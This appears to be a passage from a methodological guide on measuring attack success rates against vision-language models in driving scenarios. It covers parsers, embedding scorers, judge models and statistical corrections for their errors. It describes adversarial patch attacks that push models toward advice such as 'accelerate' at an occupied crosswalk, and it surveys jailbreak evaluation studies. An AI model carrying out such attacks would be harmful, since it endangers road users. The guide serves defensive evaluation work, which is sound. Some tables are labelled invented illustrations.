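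Restricting a model's answers makes them easy to parse, but the answers may not reflect what the model can do. Kisel and colleagues asked VLMs to reply either with a category's name or with its number in a list. LLaVA-OneVision was right for 42.6% of images when it gave names and 7.7% when it gave numbers. All its numbers were on the list, so a parser would have accepted them. Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 48.0%, and GPT-4o's only from 74.2% to 70.2%. A comparison that required numbers would have tested both object recognition and the ability to use a numbered list.

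Multiple choice can instead hide real differences between models when the wrong options are easy to rule out. Kisel and colleagues tested four VLMs on the same 625 images with three wrong options chosen at random, with three hard ones, and with the full list of categories. They took the hard options from the categories a separate image classifier most often confused with the right answer.

| Model | Random options | Hard options | All 1,000 categories |
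|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3% | 79.9% | 42.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6% | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 90.7% | 74.7% |

The four models are practically equal when the wrong options are random, but the best is 32 points ahead of the worst when the full list is used. An attack tested with random options could do considerable damage without changing any answers, because a model that can barely detect a pedestrian can still reject "teapot". The wrong options should be plausible given a damaged view of the scene, such as "empty crosswalk".

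The question can also give the model a hint. A driving VLM asked "Is there a pedestrian on the crosswalk?" has a place to check and an object to look for, which it would not be given on the road, so its answers may be more robust than its ordinary descriptions. The number of images in a request can also affect accuracy. When Kisel and colleagues sent ten images at a time instead of one, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% to 27.2%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. When all the images in a request came from the same category, Qwen3-VL tended to repeat its answer, and its accuracy rose from 63.5% to 77.0%. Successive frames from one drive are nearly identical, so the evaluator should send them separately unless the model is designed for video.

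### Comparing embeddings with reference sentences

If the evaluator can't change the prompt, the VLMs may return paragraphs with no fixed layout. The evaluator can still compare the embedding of each paragraph with that of a reference sentence. Fernandez and colleagues did this with CLIP's text encoder, which they kept fixed, and the loss

*L* = 1 − cos(*e*_output, *e*_target), where cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖).

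Here *e*_output is the embedding of the model's text and *e*_target is the embedding of the sentence the attacker wants. For the crosswalk, that sentence was "The driver should accelerate and continue forward because the road is clear". For the highway, it was "The driver should turn right to exit the highway". The cosine of the angle between the two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so *L* ranges from 0 to 2. The attacker tries to make *L* small.

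The formula works for any text, so it is attractive for models with different styles. But it gives a graded similarity, and calculating an ASR requires a pass-or-fail verdict on each output. Evaluators usually get this verdict in one of two ways. With a threshold, they count an attack as successful if the output's similarity to the target exceeds a set value. With a nearest-reference rule, they write at least one safe and one unsafe sentence and label the output according to whichever sentence is closest to it.

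Both depend heavily on the references. In the following example, a pedestrian is on the crosswalk. Model A gives the right advice, though clumsily, and model B gives dangerous advice. The similarities are invented.

| Reference sentence | Model A: "Brake now. The road is clear except for one person crossing." | Model B: "Speed up." |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe: "Accelerate, because the road is clear." | 0.83 | 0.81 |
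| Safe, version 1: "Stop." | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Safe, version 2: "Brake, because a person is crossing." | 0.90 | 0.70 |

With version 1 as the safe reference, model A's output is closer to the unsafe sentence and counts as a successful attack, while model B's output counts as safe. Both verdicts are wrong, and they make model B look more robust than model A. Version 2 gives the right verdict for both. A threshold on similarity to the unsafe sentence can't, because any value low enough to flag model B's output at 0.81 also flags model A's at 0.83.

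In this example, version 1 fails because it resembles model B's output in length and style. The evaluator can reduce this effect by writing several references for each verdict, in the styles of all the models, and averaging their embeddings. Kisel and colleagues found that such averaging matters even for single category names. They matched free-text answers to the nearest name, representing each name by either its own embedding or the average embedding of several phrases containing it. With the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B, averaging raised Qwen3-VL's measured accuracy from 59.3% to 68.7%.

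The choice of encoder also affects the comparison. With bare names and the encoder SigLIP 2, LLaVA-OneVision scored 59.4% and Qwen3-VL scored 59.3%. With averaged phrases and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Qwen3-VL was 6.7 points ahead, although neither model's answers had changed. Kisel and colleagues then used whichever encoder gave each model its highest accuracy. That is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but it could favour one side in a robustness comparison, so the evaluator should fix the encoder before the attack.

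### Negation, opposites and numbers

A cosine of −1 means that two embeddings point in opposite directions. Fernandez and colleagues describe it as completely opposite meaning, but sentences with opposite meanings seldom have opposite embeddings. They usually share a subject and most of their words, and the encoder places them close together.

The best evidence concerns negation. *Not Just What's There* (2026) plotted CLIP's embeddings of sentences such as "there is a woman" together with their negated versions. Sentences about different things lay far apart, but the two versions of the same sentence lay close together. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured the distance: adding "not" moved an embedding by 31% of its length. If both embeddings have length 1, the cosine between them is

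1 − 0.31² / 2 ≈ 0.95.

So a text that means the opposite of the target could have a loss of only about 0.05. Of the four wordings the study compared, "no" carried the weakest negation signal, and it is the word a driving model would naturally use, as in "no pedestrian".

CLIP makes similar mistakes when it matches sentences to pictures. In a multiple-choice test in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), CLIP picked the right caption 82% of the time when that caption described what was in the picture, but 3% of the time when it described what was missing. *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that CLIP also had trouble telling apart "wearing glasses" and "not wearing glasses" for photographs of faces. These tests also involve CLIP's image encoder, so they are less direct evidence about comparing two texts.

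CLIP's text encoder does capture negation. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on one of the encoder's middle layers distinguished original captions from negated ones at least 99% of the time. The cosine between final embeddings gives that information too little weight, so an evaluator with enough labelled outputs could instead train a small classifier on the encoder's internal values.

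Another option is an encoder made for comparing sentences. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* found that a Sentence Transformer separated affirmative from negated captions better than CLIP did. But Sentence-BERT, an encoder of this type, gave the lowest accuracy of the three encoders that Kisel and colleagues used to match answers to averaged category phrases.

Opposites and numbers probably cause similar trouble, although there is less evidence. "Two pedestrians" and "three pedestrians" differ in one word. So do "turn left to exit the highway" and "turn right to exit the highway", and in the highway scenario that word separates the dangerous instruction from its opposite. The evaluator can test an encoder for this in a few minutes by comparing pairs of opposites with pairs of paraphrases. If the encoder places "turn left" closer to "turn right" than to "take the exit on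 the left", it can't score the highway scenario.

### What the encoder never reads

CLIP's text encoder also has a limit of 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 55 to 60 English words. *Data Alignment for Zero-Shot Concept Generation in Dermatology AI* (2024) explains that anything beyond the limit is usually cut off. About 13% of the medical captions in that study were too long, although the average length was only 35 tokens. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), practically all of the long, detailed captions exceeded CLIP's limit, and 22 to 40% exceeded the 248-token limit of LongCLIP, a version adapted for longer text.

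A driving VLM that describes the scene before recommending an action puts the most important words last. Suppose it writes 90 words about the street and ends with "brake for the pedestrian". If an attack changes only the ending, to "accelerate", the encoder returns the same embedding because its length limit cuts off the text before the ending. The similarity to the target stays the same even though the attack has completely changed the car's instructions. A model that gives its recommendation first would not have this problem, so the limit can favour one architecture's output style over another's.

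Text within the limit may not count equally either. *Long-CLIP* (2024) gave CLIP increasingly long captions and measured how well it found the matching image. Accuracy improved only slowly after 20 tokens, so the paper put CLIP's effective length at 20 tokens or fewer. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) put copies of the sentence "This is a photo." in front of captions that were well within the limit. The copies contain no information about the image, but they made every CLIP variant tested worse at matching captions to images, with very large drops for SigLIP and SigLIP 2. A polite preamble at the start of each answer could have the same effect on a VLM's score.

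*β-CLIP* (2025) describes several encoders with longer limits, including one that can handle text of any length. A longer limit prevents truncation, but the encoder may still give the last sentence too little weight. It is safer to extract the recommendation first and embed only that, or to ask the model for a one-sentence answer.

### Asking a judge

A judge, which may be a language model or a person, reads the output and decides what it means. Either kind of judge needs a written rubric with instructions and examples of borderline cases. For the crosswalk, the rubric might read: "Answer yes if the text states or clearly implies that a person is on the crosswalk now. A person on the pavement or in an advertisement does not count." A judge can interpret "free of pedestrians" and can find a recommendation at the end of a long paragraph, but it discards anything in the output that isn't needed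 to answer the rubric's question.

The rubric must define how specific an answer has to be. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025) used a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to judge whether VLMs had named the object in a picture. Llama accepted "food" for a picture of a salad, which is true but doesn't show that the VLM can recognise salads. It rejected "creamy sauce", which was closer in meaning to the right answer by embedding similarity. A similarly lenient judge might count "there is activity ahead" as detecting a pedestrian, so a successful attack would seem to have failed.

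The judge should not know which model wrote the text or whether the scene contained a patch. It should see only the text, because a judge model that also sees the attacked image may be fooled by the same patch. If the judge chooses between two descriptions, the evaluator should ask twice, reversing their order the second time, and record the case as undecided if the verdict changes. The evaluator should also keep the exact version of the judge model, since an update could change the results.

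People make mistakes too. Kisel and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel ImageNet pictures, then showed them some of the most disputed ones again with suggestions that included GPT-4o's answer and their own first label. For about half of the disputed pictures with one label, the annotators decided that the first label had been completely wrong. The suggestions may have influenced them, and labelling a picture is harder than deciding whether a sentence says "brake". Still, one person's reading of an ambiguous output does not settle what it means.

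### How far accuracy moves with the rule

Two studies show how much these choices matter for VLMs that classify images in free text. Both measured accuracy without an attack, but measuring attack success rate (ASR) also requires judging whether a free-text answer matches a label.

Kisel and colleagues scored four models on 31,250 ImageNet pictures in three ways. For the first two, they gave the models the full list of categories. The first method required an exact match, so any answer outside the list counted as wrong. The second used an embedding to replace any such answer with the most similar category. For the third, they gave the models no list and converted all of the free-form answers in the same way.

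| Model | List, exact match | List, nearest name | No list, nearest name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

The first two columns score the same answers under different rules, and changing the rule alone puts Qwen3-VL ahead of InternVL3.5. In the last column, LLaVA-OneVision also overtakes InternVL3.5, which it trailed by more than 20 points under exact matching. Removing the list helped two of the models and hurt the other two, so no single format works best for all four.

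The nearest-name rule assigns a category to every answer, including the roughly 6% of GPT-4o's out-of-list answers that amounted to "I don't know". Among pictures that had a correct label, the study's counts imply that the rule matched 40% of LLaVA-OneVision's out-of-list answers to that label, but only 21% of InternVL3.5's. The evaluator could set a minimum similarity and treat any answer below it as unusable.

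*On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* compared four rules on 13 models and ten collections of images. One rule checked whether the correct name appeared in the answer. This marked "sofa" wrong for a couch, and it could also miss a real mistake, such as "trash can" for a can. The second rule was the Llama judge. The other two used Sentence-BERT to measure the similarity of the correct name to the whole answer, or to the answer's separate phrases. Here are the scores of two of the models on everyday objects and places, and on exact models of cars and aircraft:

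| Rule | InternVL2 8B, everyday | LLaVA-OneVision 7B, everyday | InternVL2 8B, cars and aircraft | LLaVA-OneVision 7B, cars and aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name appears in the answer | 40.6 | 30.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Judge accepts the answer | 74.4 | 53.2 | 32.5 | 76.7 |
| Similarity of the whole answer | 48.2 | 56.1 | 36.0 | 31.9 |
| Similarity by phrase | 74.0 | 62.0 | 49.4 | 32.4 |

On everyday pictures, InternVL2 leads by 21.2 points according to the judge but trails by 7.9 when the rule compares whole answers, probably because its answers are longer. Its score rises from 48.2 to 74.0 when the rule is applied to separate phrases, which suggests that it gave the right name inside a longer sentence. The study also uses answer length to explain why a simpler system, which gave short answers, ranked highest on whole-answer similarity.

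On cars and aircraft, LLaVA-OneVision never gave the exact name, yet the judge accepted 76.7% of its answers. This would fit a model that keeps answering "car" or "aeroplane". The judge's verdict is useful if the shared predicate is "is there a vehicle?" but not if it is "which model of car is this?". The percentages and similarity scores are on different scales, so only the order of the models can be compared across rules, not the size of the gaps between them.

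### Keep the optimising converter out of the scoring

Some attacks need their own converter. Fernandez and colleagues improved each patch by trying small random changes and moving in whatever direction lowered the CLIP loss, which took about 6,000 queries per patch. The search may settle on a patch that produces a harmless text, such as "the driver should not accelerate because the road is not clear", if CLIP rates that text as very similar to the target sentence.

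If the same converter then scores the attack, it will count its own errors as successes. An ordinary converter error happens by chance, but here the attacker has spent thousands of queries looking for outputs that score well, including outputs that score well by mistake. The errors may also differ between models, because a VLM that writes long and varied texts gives the search more of them to find. In this invented case, people read the same 100 attacked outputs from each model:

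| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR by the converter that optimised the attack | 80% | 70% |
| ASR by human reading | 55% | 68% |

The optimising converter makes model A look weaker, but people reading the outputs would conclude that model B is.

Fernandez and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring detection with keywords and comparing scene descriptions with Sentence-BERT. It is less clear whether the group avoided it in a second study, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025). That study optimised patches with the same CLIP loss, and its method diagram also shows a CLIP text encoder that normalises the outputs "for consistent scoring". Using one encoder for every model makes the scoring consistent but not independent of the attack.

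The scoring converter should be a different type of converter, not just a different encoder. SigLIP is so similar to CLIP in purpose and training that it may share CLIP's mistakes, whereas a yes-or-no question or a human reader would probably lead to different ones. The evaluator must also not use the scoring converter to choose between attacks, because making ten patches and reporting the one with the highest final score is another form of optimisation. The evaluator can instead choose the patch on separate scenes, then score it once on the test scenes.

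### Which converter to use

The simplest converter that can answer the predicate is usually the best, because its mistakes are the easiest to find. The choice depends on the mix of outputs:

| Outputs in the comparison | Suitable converter | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, boxes and pixel categories | A parser for each model | Thresholds that favour one model |
| Boxes or labels, and a VLM with an adjustable prompt | A parser for the first, a restricted answer for the VLM | The question or format changes how well the VLM performs |
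| VLMs that each have a fixed layout | A parser for each layout | Unusable answers, especially under attack |
| Free text from VLMs with fixed prompts, and a yes-or-no predicate | A judge model with a rubric, and people to check a sample | A judge that is too lenient or too strict |
| Short free-text answers, and many possible categories | Nearest category name by embedding, with a minimum similarity | Results that depend on the encoder and the wording of the names |
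| Long free text with the recommendation at the end | Extraction of the recommendation, then a judge | Extraction that misses the recommendation |
| Any text output that an attack has optimised through an embedding | A restricted answer, a judge model or a human reader | Scoring with the converter that guided the attack |

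## Measure the converter's errors separately for each model

Scoring every model with the same converter stops an evaluator from choosing a lenient rule for a favourite. But the converter can still make two equally vulnerable models appear to differ in robustness if it makes more mistakes, or different kinds of mistakes, on one model's outputs than on the other's.

### How converter errors change the attack success rate

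Two numbers describe the errors of a converter that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. False positives make a model look less robust than it is.

Let *a* be the true success rate. A share *a* of the attacked outputs are real failures of the model, and the converter counts a fraction TPR of them. The other 1 − *a* are failed attacks, and the converter wrongly counts a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives

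expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail under half of all attacks. The judge is 80% accurate on each system's outputs, yet it measures an ASR of 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. Only one pair of error rates fits each set of figures:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
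| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Measured ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Models A and B each face 100 attacks, and 50 succeed against each model. On model A, the judge counts 46 attacks as successes, made up of 38 that succeeded and 8 that failed. On model B, it counts 60, made up of 45 that succeeded and 15 that failed. The judge makes 20 mistakes on each model, but most of those on model A are missed successes, while most of those on model B are false alarms. Checking that a converter is equally accurate on every model is therefore not enough.

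An evaluator who knows the error rates can solve the formula for *a*:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For model A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50, and for model B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is.

If the converter had the same TPR and FPR on both models, the measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. The models would still rank in the correct order as long as TPR exceeded FPR, but they would look more alike than they are.

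The size of the error also depends on how often the attack works. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, the same rates as for model B. That judge marks answers as correct or incorrect, but the algebra is the same. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 0.75 and too low when it is above. With model A's rates, the crossing point is 0.40. False positives distort the measured rate most when a model is robust, because nearly all the attacks on it fail. If only 5% of attacks worked on each model, the measured rates would be 19% for model A and 33% for model B.

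### Evidence that the errors differ

The evidence comes from earlier chatbot studies, collected by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which judges decide whether a model complied with a harmful request. Claude 2.1 often gave a distinctive kind of safe answer that both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 misclassified as harmful, a mistake they rarely made on other models. Another study found that measured ASR fell as outputs got longer. Chouldechova and colleagues think the judge's errors may vary with length, which is plausible, though the finding doesn't prove it. Judge models can also favour their own text, so an evaluator should avoid a judge built on the same language model as one of the VLMs under test.

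Attacks can cause additional converter errors. One jailbreak study had to filter out answers that consisted only of special markers, such as the end-of-text marker, because its judge had counted them as harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest test of judges on attacked outputs among these studies. People labelled 6,642 answers that four chatbots gave under five kinds of attack, and the researchers compared the labels with the verdicts of four judge models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than guessing. One judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unaltered harmful requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. The judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a panel of judges is not a safe substitute for human labels.

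These accuracies are probably lower than an evaluator would see in ordinary use. To save effort, the researchers asked people to label only the answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the flagged answers (22%) were harmful, although its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.

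The audit also shows that repeated attempts produce more false positives as well as more real successes. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, and evaluators usually count the request as a success if the judge flags any attempt. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the researchers allowed for the judge's false positives and the lowest afterwards.

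### Separate the criterion from the error

An evaluator can't measure TPR and FPR without first defining what counts as a success, and many studies don't define it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 papers that attack language models to test their safety, 66 of which report an ASR. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model.

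To see whether this affects results, Wan and colleagues gave identical outputs to eight evaluators in common use, including a search for refusal phrases, safety classifiers and GPT-4o with four different prompts. The outputs came from two versions of Llama, each attacked with the same 520 harmful requests. For one of the two attacks, a researcher also labelled every answer by hand. The hand labels show almost no difference between the models, but two of the evaluators disagreed about which was weaker. The study's counts give their error rates on each model:

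| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes by hand label | 22 of 520 (4.2%) | 26 of 520 (5.0%) |
| HarmBench classifier: ASR | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| HarmBench classifier: TPR | 77% | 38% |
| HarmBench classifier: FPR | 1.2% | 0% |
| OpenAI Moderation: ASR | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation: TPR | 32% | 23% |
| OpenAI Moderation: FPR | 2.2% | 6.9% |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look more robust mainly because it missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3. OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look weaker because it raised 34 false alarms on that model and 11 on the other. These counts are small, and the gap measured by the HarmBench classifier was not statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

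Some of these disagreements are about the criterion. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 successes it missed answered requests for misinformation. Passing them may have been correct by its own definition of harm. Other disagreements are errors. Of OpenAI Moderation's 34 false alarms on Llama-3, 32 were on answers containing a refusal phrase, mostly refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. It scores the answer without the request, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb. The HarmBench classifier's misses are harder to explain. Fourteen of the 16 on Llama-3 concerned misinformation such as fake news and fake reviews, and either a stricter criterion or a mistake could have caused them.

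The cutoff for a graded score can also change the result. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successful attacks gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. Evaluators make the same kind of choice when they set a detector's confidence threshold.

In a driving test, the criterion might turn on the advice "slow down" when a pedestrian is already on the crosswalk. Some people would call that unsafe because the car has to stop, and others would accept it. Suppose two VLMs give this advice in 100 attacked scenes (the numbers are invented):

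| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Accelerate" | 40 | 30 |
| "Slow down" | 0 | 25 |
| "Brake" | 60 | 45 |
| ASR if "slow down" is safe | 40% | 30% |
| ASR if "slow down" is unsafe | 40% | 55% |

A perfect converter could produce either row of ASRs, so correcting for its errors would not show which model is weaker. The evaluator has to decide whether "slow down" counts as safe and state that decision in the rubric.

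To tell the two problems apart, two people can label the same outputs independently. If they disagree on an output and the criterion gives a clear answer, one of them made a mistake. If the criterion gives no answer, it is incomplete, and the evaluator should extend it and relabel the affected outputs. Wan and colleagues wrote their criterion after a trial run on 520 other answers and fixed it before the main labelling. However, only one person labelled the answers, so nobody knows how often a second person using the same criterion would have disagreed.

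### How to audit a converter

With the criterion settled, the audit compares the converter's verdicts with human labels, separately for each model:

1. Draw a random sample of each model's outputs from clean scenes and another from attacked scenes.
2. Remove the model's name, the converter's verdict and any sign of whether the scene was attacked, then shuffle the outputs together.
3. Have two people label each output using the rubric, and settle their disagreements before comparing anything with the converter.
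4. Calculate TPR and FPR for each model, clean and attacked, with a 95% interval for each rate.
5. Correct each model's ASR with its own error rates under attack, and report the raw and corrected figures together.

The labellers should practise first. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, hired labellers had to pass a quiz of ten examples, and a later check of 90 labelled answers found 95% agreement on whether each was harmful.

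Labellers can't be fully blinded when one model returns boxes and another returns paragraphs, but they can work without knowing which scenes contained a patch. For a detector, the evaluator can hide the patch by drawing the model's boxes on the clean version of each frame. A VLM's writing style may also reveal which model it is, which is another reason to use labellers who have no stake in the result.

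The audit needs both clean and attacked samples because an attack can change how a model writes. If the FPR is 3% on a VLM's clean outputs and 15% on its attacked ones, part of the measured ASR comes from outputs the converter misreads. Clean scenes usually produce few real failures, so they give a better estimate of the FPR than of the TPR. The correction should therefore use the rates measured under attack.

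The precision of the TPR depends on how many successful attacks the sample contains. If the converter catches 90 of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.94, compared with 0.60 to 0.98 if it catches 9 of 10. When an attack works 5% of the time, 200 randomly chosen outputs will contain only about ten successes.

The evaluator can find more real attack successes by labelling a larger share of the outputs the converter flagged than of the rest, but must then weight the results. Suppose the converter flags 50 of 1,000 outputs. People label all 50 and find 40 real successes, then label 200 of the other 950 and find two more. Each of those 200 represents 4.75 outputs, so the two successes represent about 9.5. The true positive rate (TPR) is 40 / 49.5, or about 81%. Without the weights, it would seem to be 40 / 42, or about 95%. The weighted counts also give the corrected attack success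 rate (ASR), which is 49.5 / 1,000, or about 5%.

Labelling only the flagged outputs saves more work, but it measures only the converter's precision (the share of flagged outputs that are real successes), not how many successes the converter missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects ASRs by multiplying them by precision, which removes the false positives but doesn't restore the missed successes. This correction would give 0.38 for model A and 0.45 for model B in the example where both have a true rate of 0.50, so model B would still look weaker.

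### Carry the uncertainty through

A corrected ASR is less certain than it looks because it depends on three estimates: the raw ASR, the TPR and the FPR. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

Var(*a*) ≈ [ ASR(1 − ASR)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *a*² TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)².

Here *n* is the number of outputs that only the converter scored, *m*₁ is the number of hand-labelled successful attacks, and *m*₀ is the number of hand-labelled failed attacks. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate.

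Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is another way to combine the two kinds of score. It measures how far the converter's rate exceeds the human rate in the labelled sample and subtracts that excess from the raw ASR. A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the hand-labelled rate and gives the converter less weight the worse it is. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a lower variance than the inverted formula in large samples, and that PPI++ is as precise as possible for yes-or-no labels.

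For model B, with 500 outputs scored only by the judge and another 200 labelled by hand, the published variance formulas give these results:

| Method | Estimate and 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Raw ASR | 0.60 ± 0.04 |
| Inverted formula | 0.50 ± 0.11 |
| PPI | 0.50 ± 0.07 |
| PPI++ | 0.50 ± 0.06 |
| The 200 hand labels alone | 0.50 ± 0.07 |

The raw ASR has the narrowest interval, but it excludes the true rate. Scoring more outputs with the judge would narrow the interval further without removing the bias. The inverted formula is unbiased but imprecise. With similar samples for both models, their corrected rates would have to differ by about 0.16 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

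The last row suggests that the converter may not have been worth using. Lee and colleagues compared the inverted formula with hand labels alone, assuming that the judge could score an unlimited number of outputs. Their result implies that if TPR and 1 − FPR are equal, both must be at least 85% before the judge can help. None of the seven judges they tested on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers met their condition, although one did on an easier set. For a driving test with a few hundred attacked outputs per model, labelling all of them by hand may be simpler and more precise.

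The inverted formula's one advantage over PPI is that it still works if attacks succeed more often in the test than in the labelled sample, provided TPR and FPR stay the same. If the labelled sample for model B came from a weaker attack that worked 20% of the time, the judge would overestimate the success rate in that sample by 0.22. PPI would subtract 0.22 from 0.60 to get 0.38, while the inverted formula would still give 0.50. Drawing the labelled sample at random from the attacked outputs under test avoids the problem, and PPI++ is then the better choice.

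All these calculations assume that outputs are independent, but frames from the same drive are not. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faced a similar problem when it used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from scientific reviews were similar. It checked the model against 164 hand-labelled pairs, then repeated the correction 10,000 times. Each time, it drew a new random set of papers, keeping all the pairs from a paper together, and new values of the two error rates from the range consistent with the hand labels. It used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In a driving test, the evaluator could do the same with whole drives instead of papers.

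### When correction makes the comparison worse

The inverted formula divides by TPR − FPR (Youden's J), so it magnifies errors in the estimated rates when J is small. If the audit overestimates the FPR by three percentage points, the corrected rate for model B, with a J of 0.60, falls from 0.50 to 0.47. For a converter with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.50, and therefore a J of 0.10, the same error lowers the corrected rate from 0.50 to 0.29. If TPR equals FPR, the measured ASR is the same however often the attack works, so no formula can recover the true rate.

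Using one set of error rates for both models halves the labelling but can make the comparison less accurate. If the evaluator averaged the rates of models A and B, the TPR would be 0.83 and the FPR 0.23. The corrected ASRs would be 0.38 and 0.62, so the false gap would grow from 0.14 to 0.23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real judges, though without an attack. He compared how accurately Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points ahead. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's, and the methods gave these estimates of Gemma 3's lead:

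| Method | Gemma 3's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Inverted formula, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Inverted formula, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates between models made an already wrong answer much more extreme. Using separate rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ put the right model ahead, but its estimate of the lead was about three times too large. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically equal and the judge's J differed less between them, the shared correction still gave Qwen 2.5 a clear lead.

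Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them, as a warning against sharing error rates between models. There can be a serious problem even when that difference is zero. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, J is 0.60 for both models, yet their measured ASRs are 14 points apart. Fiedler does say that a small difference isn't sufficient grounds for sharing, and his checklist also asks for the underlying error rates, which are the figures to compare.

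If J is close to zero for any model in the comparison, the evaluator should find a better converter or label that model's outputs by hand. Choosing the correction that gives the most convincing result would add another source of bias.

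## Attack every model with comparable strength

Because any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, a model can look robust merely because the attack suits it badly. Suppose that the converter makes no errors and the test set is very large. Let *W*(*m*) be the success rate of the best possible attack on model *m* within the threat model. The evaluator's own attack can't do better than that, so

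ASR(*m*) = *W*(*m*) − *d*(*m*),

where *d*(*m*), the shortfall, is zero or more. For two models A and B,

ASR(A) − ASR(B) = [*W*(A) − *W*(B)] − [*d*(A) − *d*(B)].

A weak attack distorts the robustness gap between two models only if it falls further short of the best possible attack on one than on the other. Suppose the best possible attack would succeed 80% of the time on both models, but the evaluator's attack succeeds 75% of the time on A and 40% on B. B then looks far more robust only because the attack doesn't suit it.

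An attack can therefore prove that a model is weak, but not that it is strong. To prove that A is more robust than B, the evaluator needs a guaranteed minimum for A's robust accuracy. Certified methods provide one by proving that no permitted change to a given image can alter the model's answer. If a certificate guarantees 50% for A and an attack has already reduced B to 45%, A is more robust. Croce and colleagues left certified guarantees out of RobustBench because the guarantees are often far below a model's real robustness, especially when its developers didn't train it for certification. In practice, most comparisons depend on attacks, so the evaluator has to make the attacks comparably strong.

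### Three meanings of "equal"

An evaluator can use the same attacked inputs for every model, use the same attack procedure for every model, or look for the strongest attack on each one, and each choice supports a different claim.

| What is equal | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| The attacked inputs | Which model copes better with these particular inputs |
| The procedure and the number of queries | Which model holds out better against an attacker who uses this method and makes this much effort |
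| The threat model, with the strongest attack found for each model | Which model has the lower known worst-case robustness |

Testing every model on the same attacked images can still be unfair, because the results depend on which models were used to make the images. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, made attacked versions of 2,000 ImageNet photographs using eight source models. Four had ordinary training and four had adversarial training, which uses attacked images to make a model more robust. They then tested 16 other models on the images, half of them adversarially trained. The table gives the average accuracy of those 16 models.

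| Source of the attacked images | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 48.09% | 32.88% |
| Adversarially trained models | 13.16% | 26.58% |

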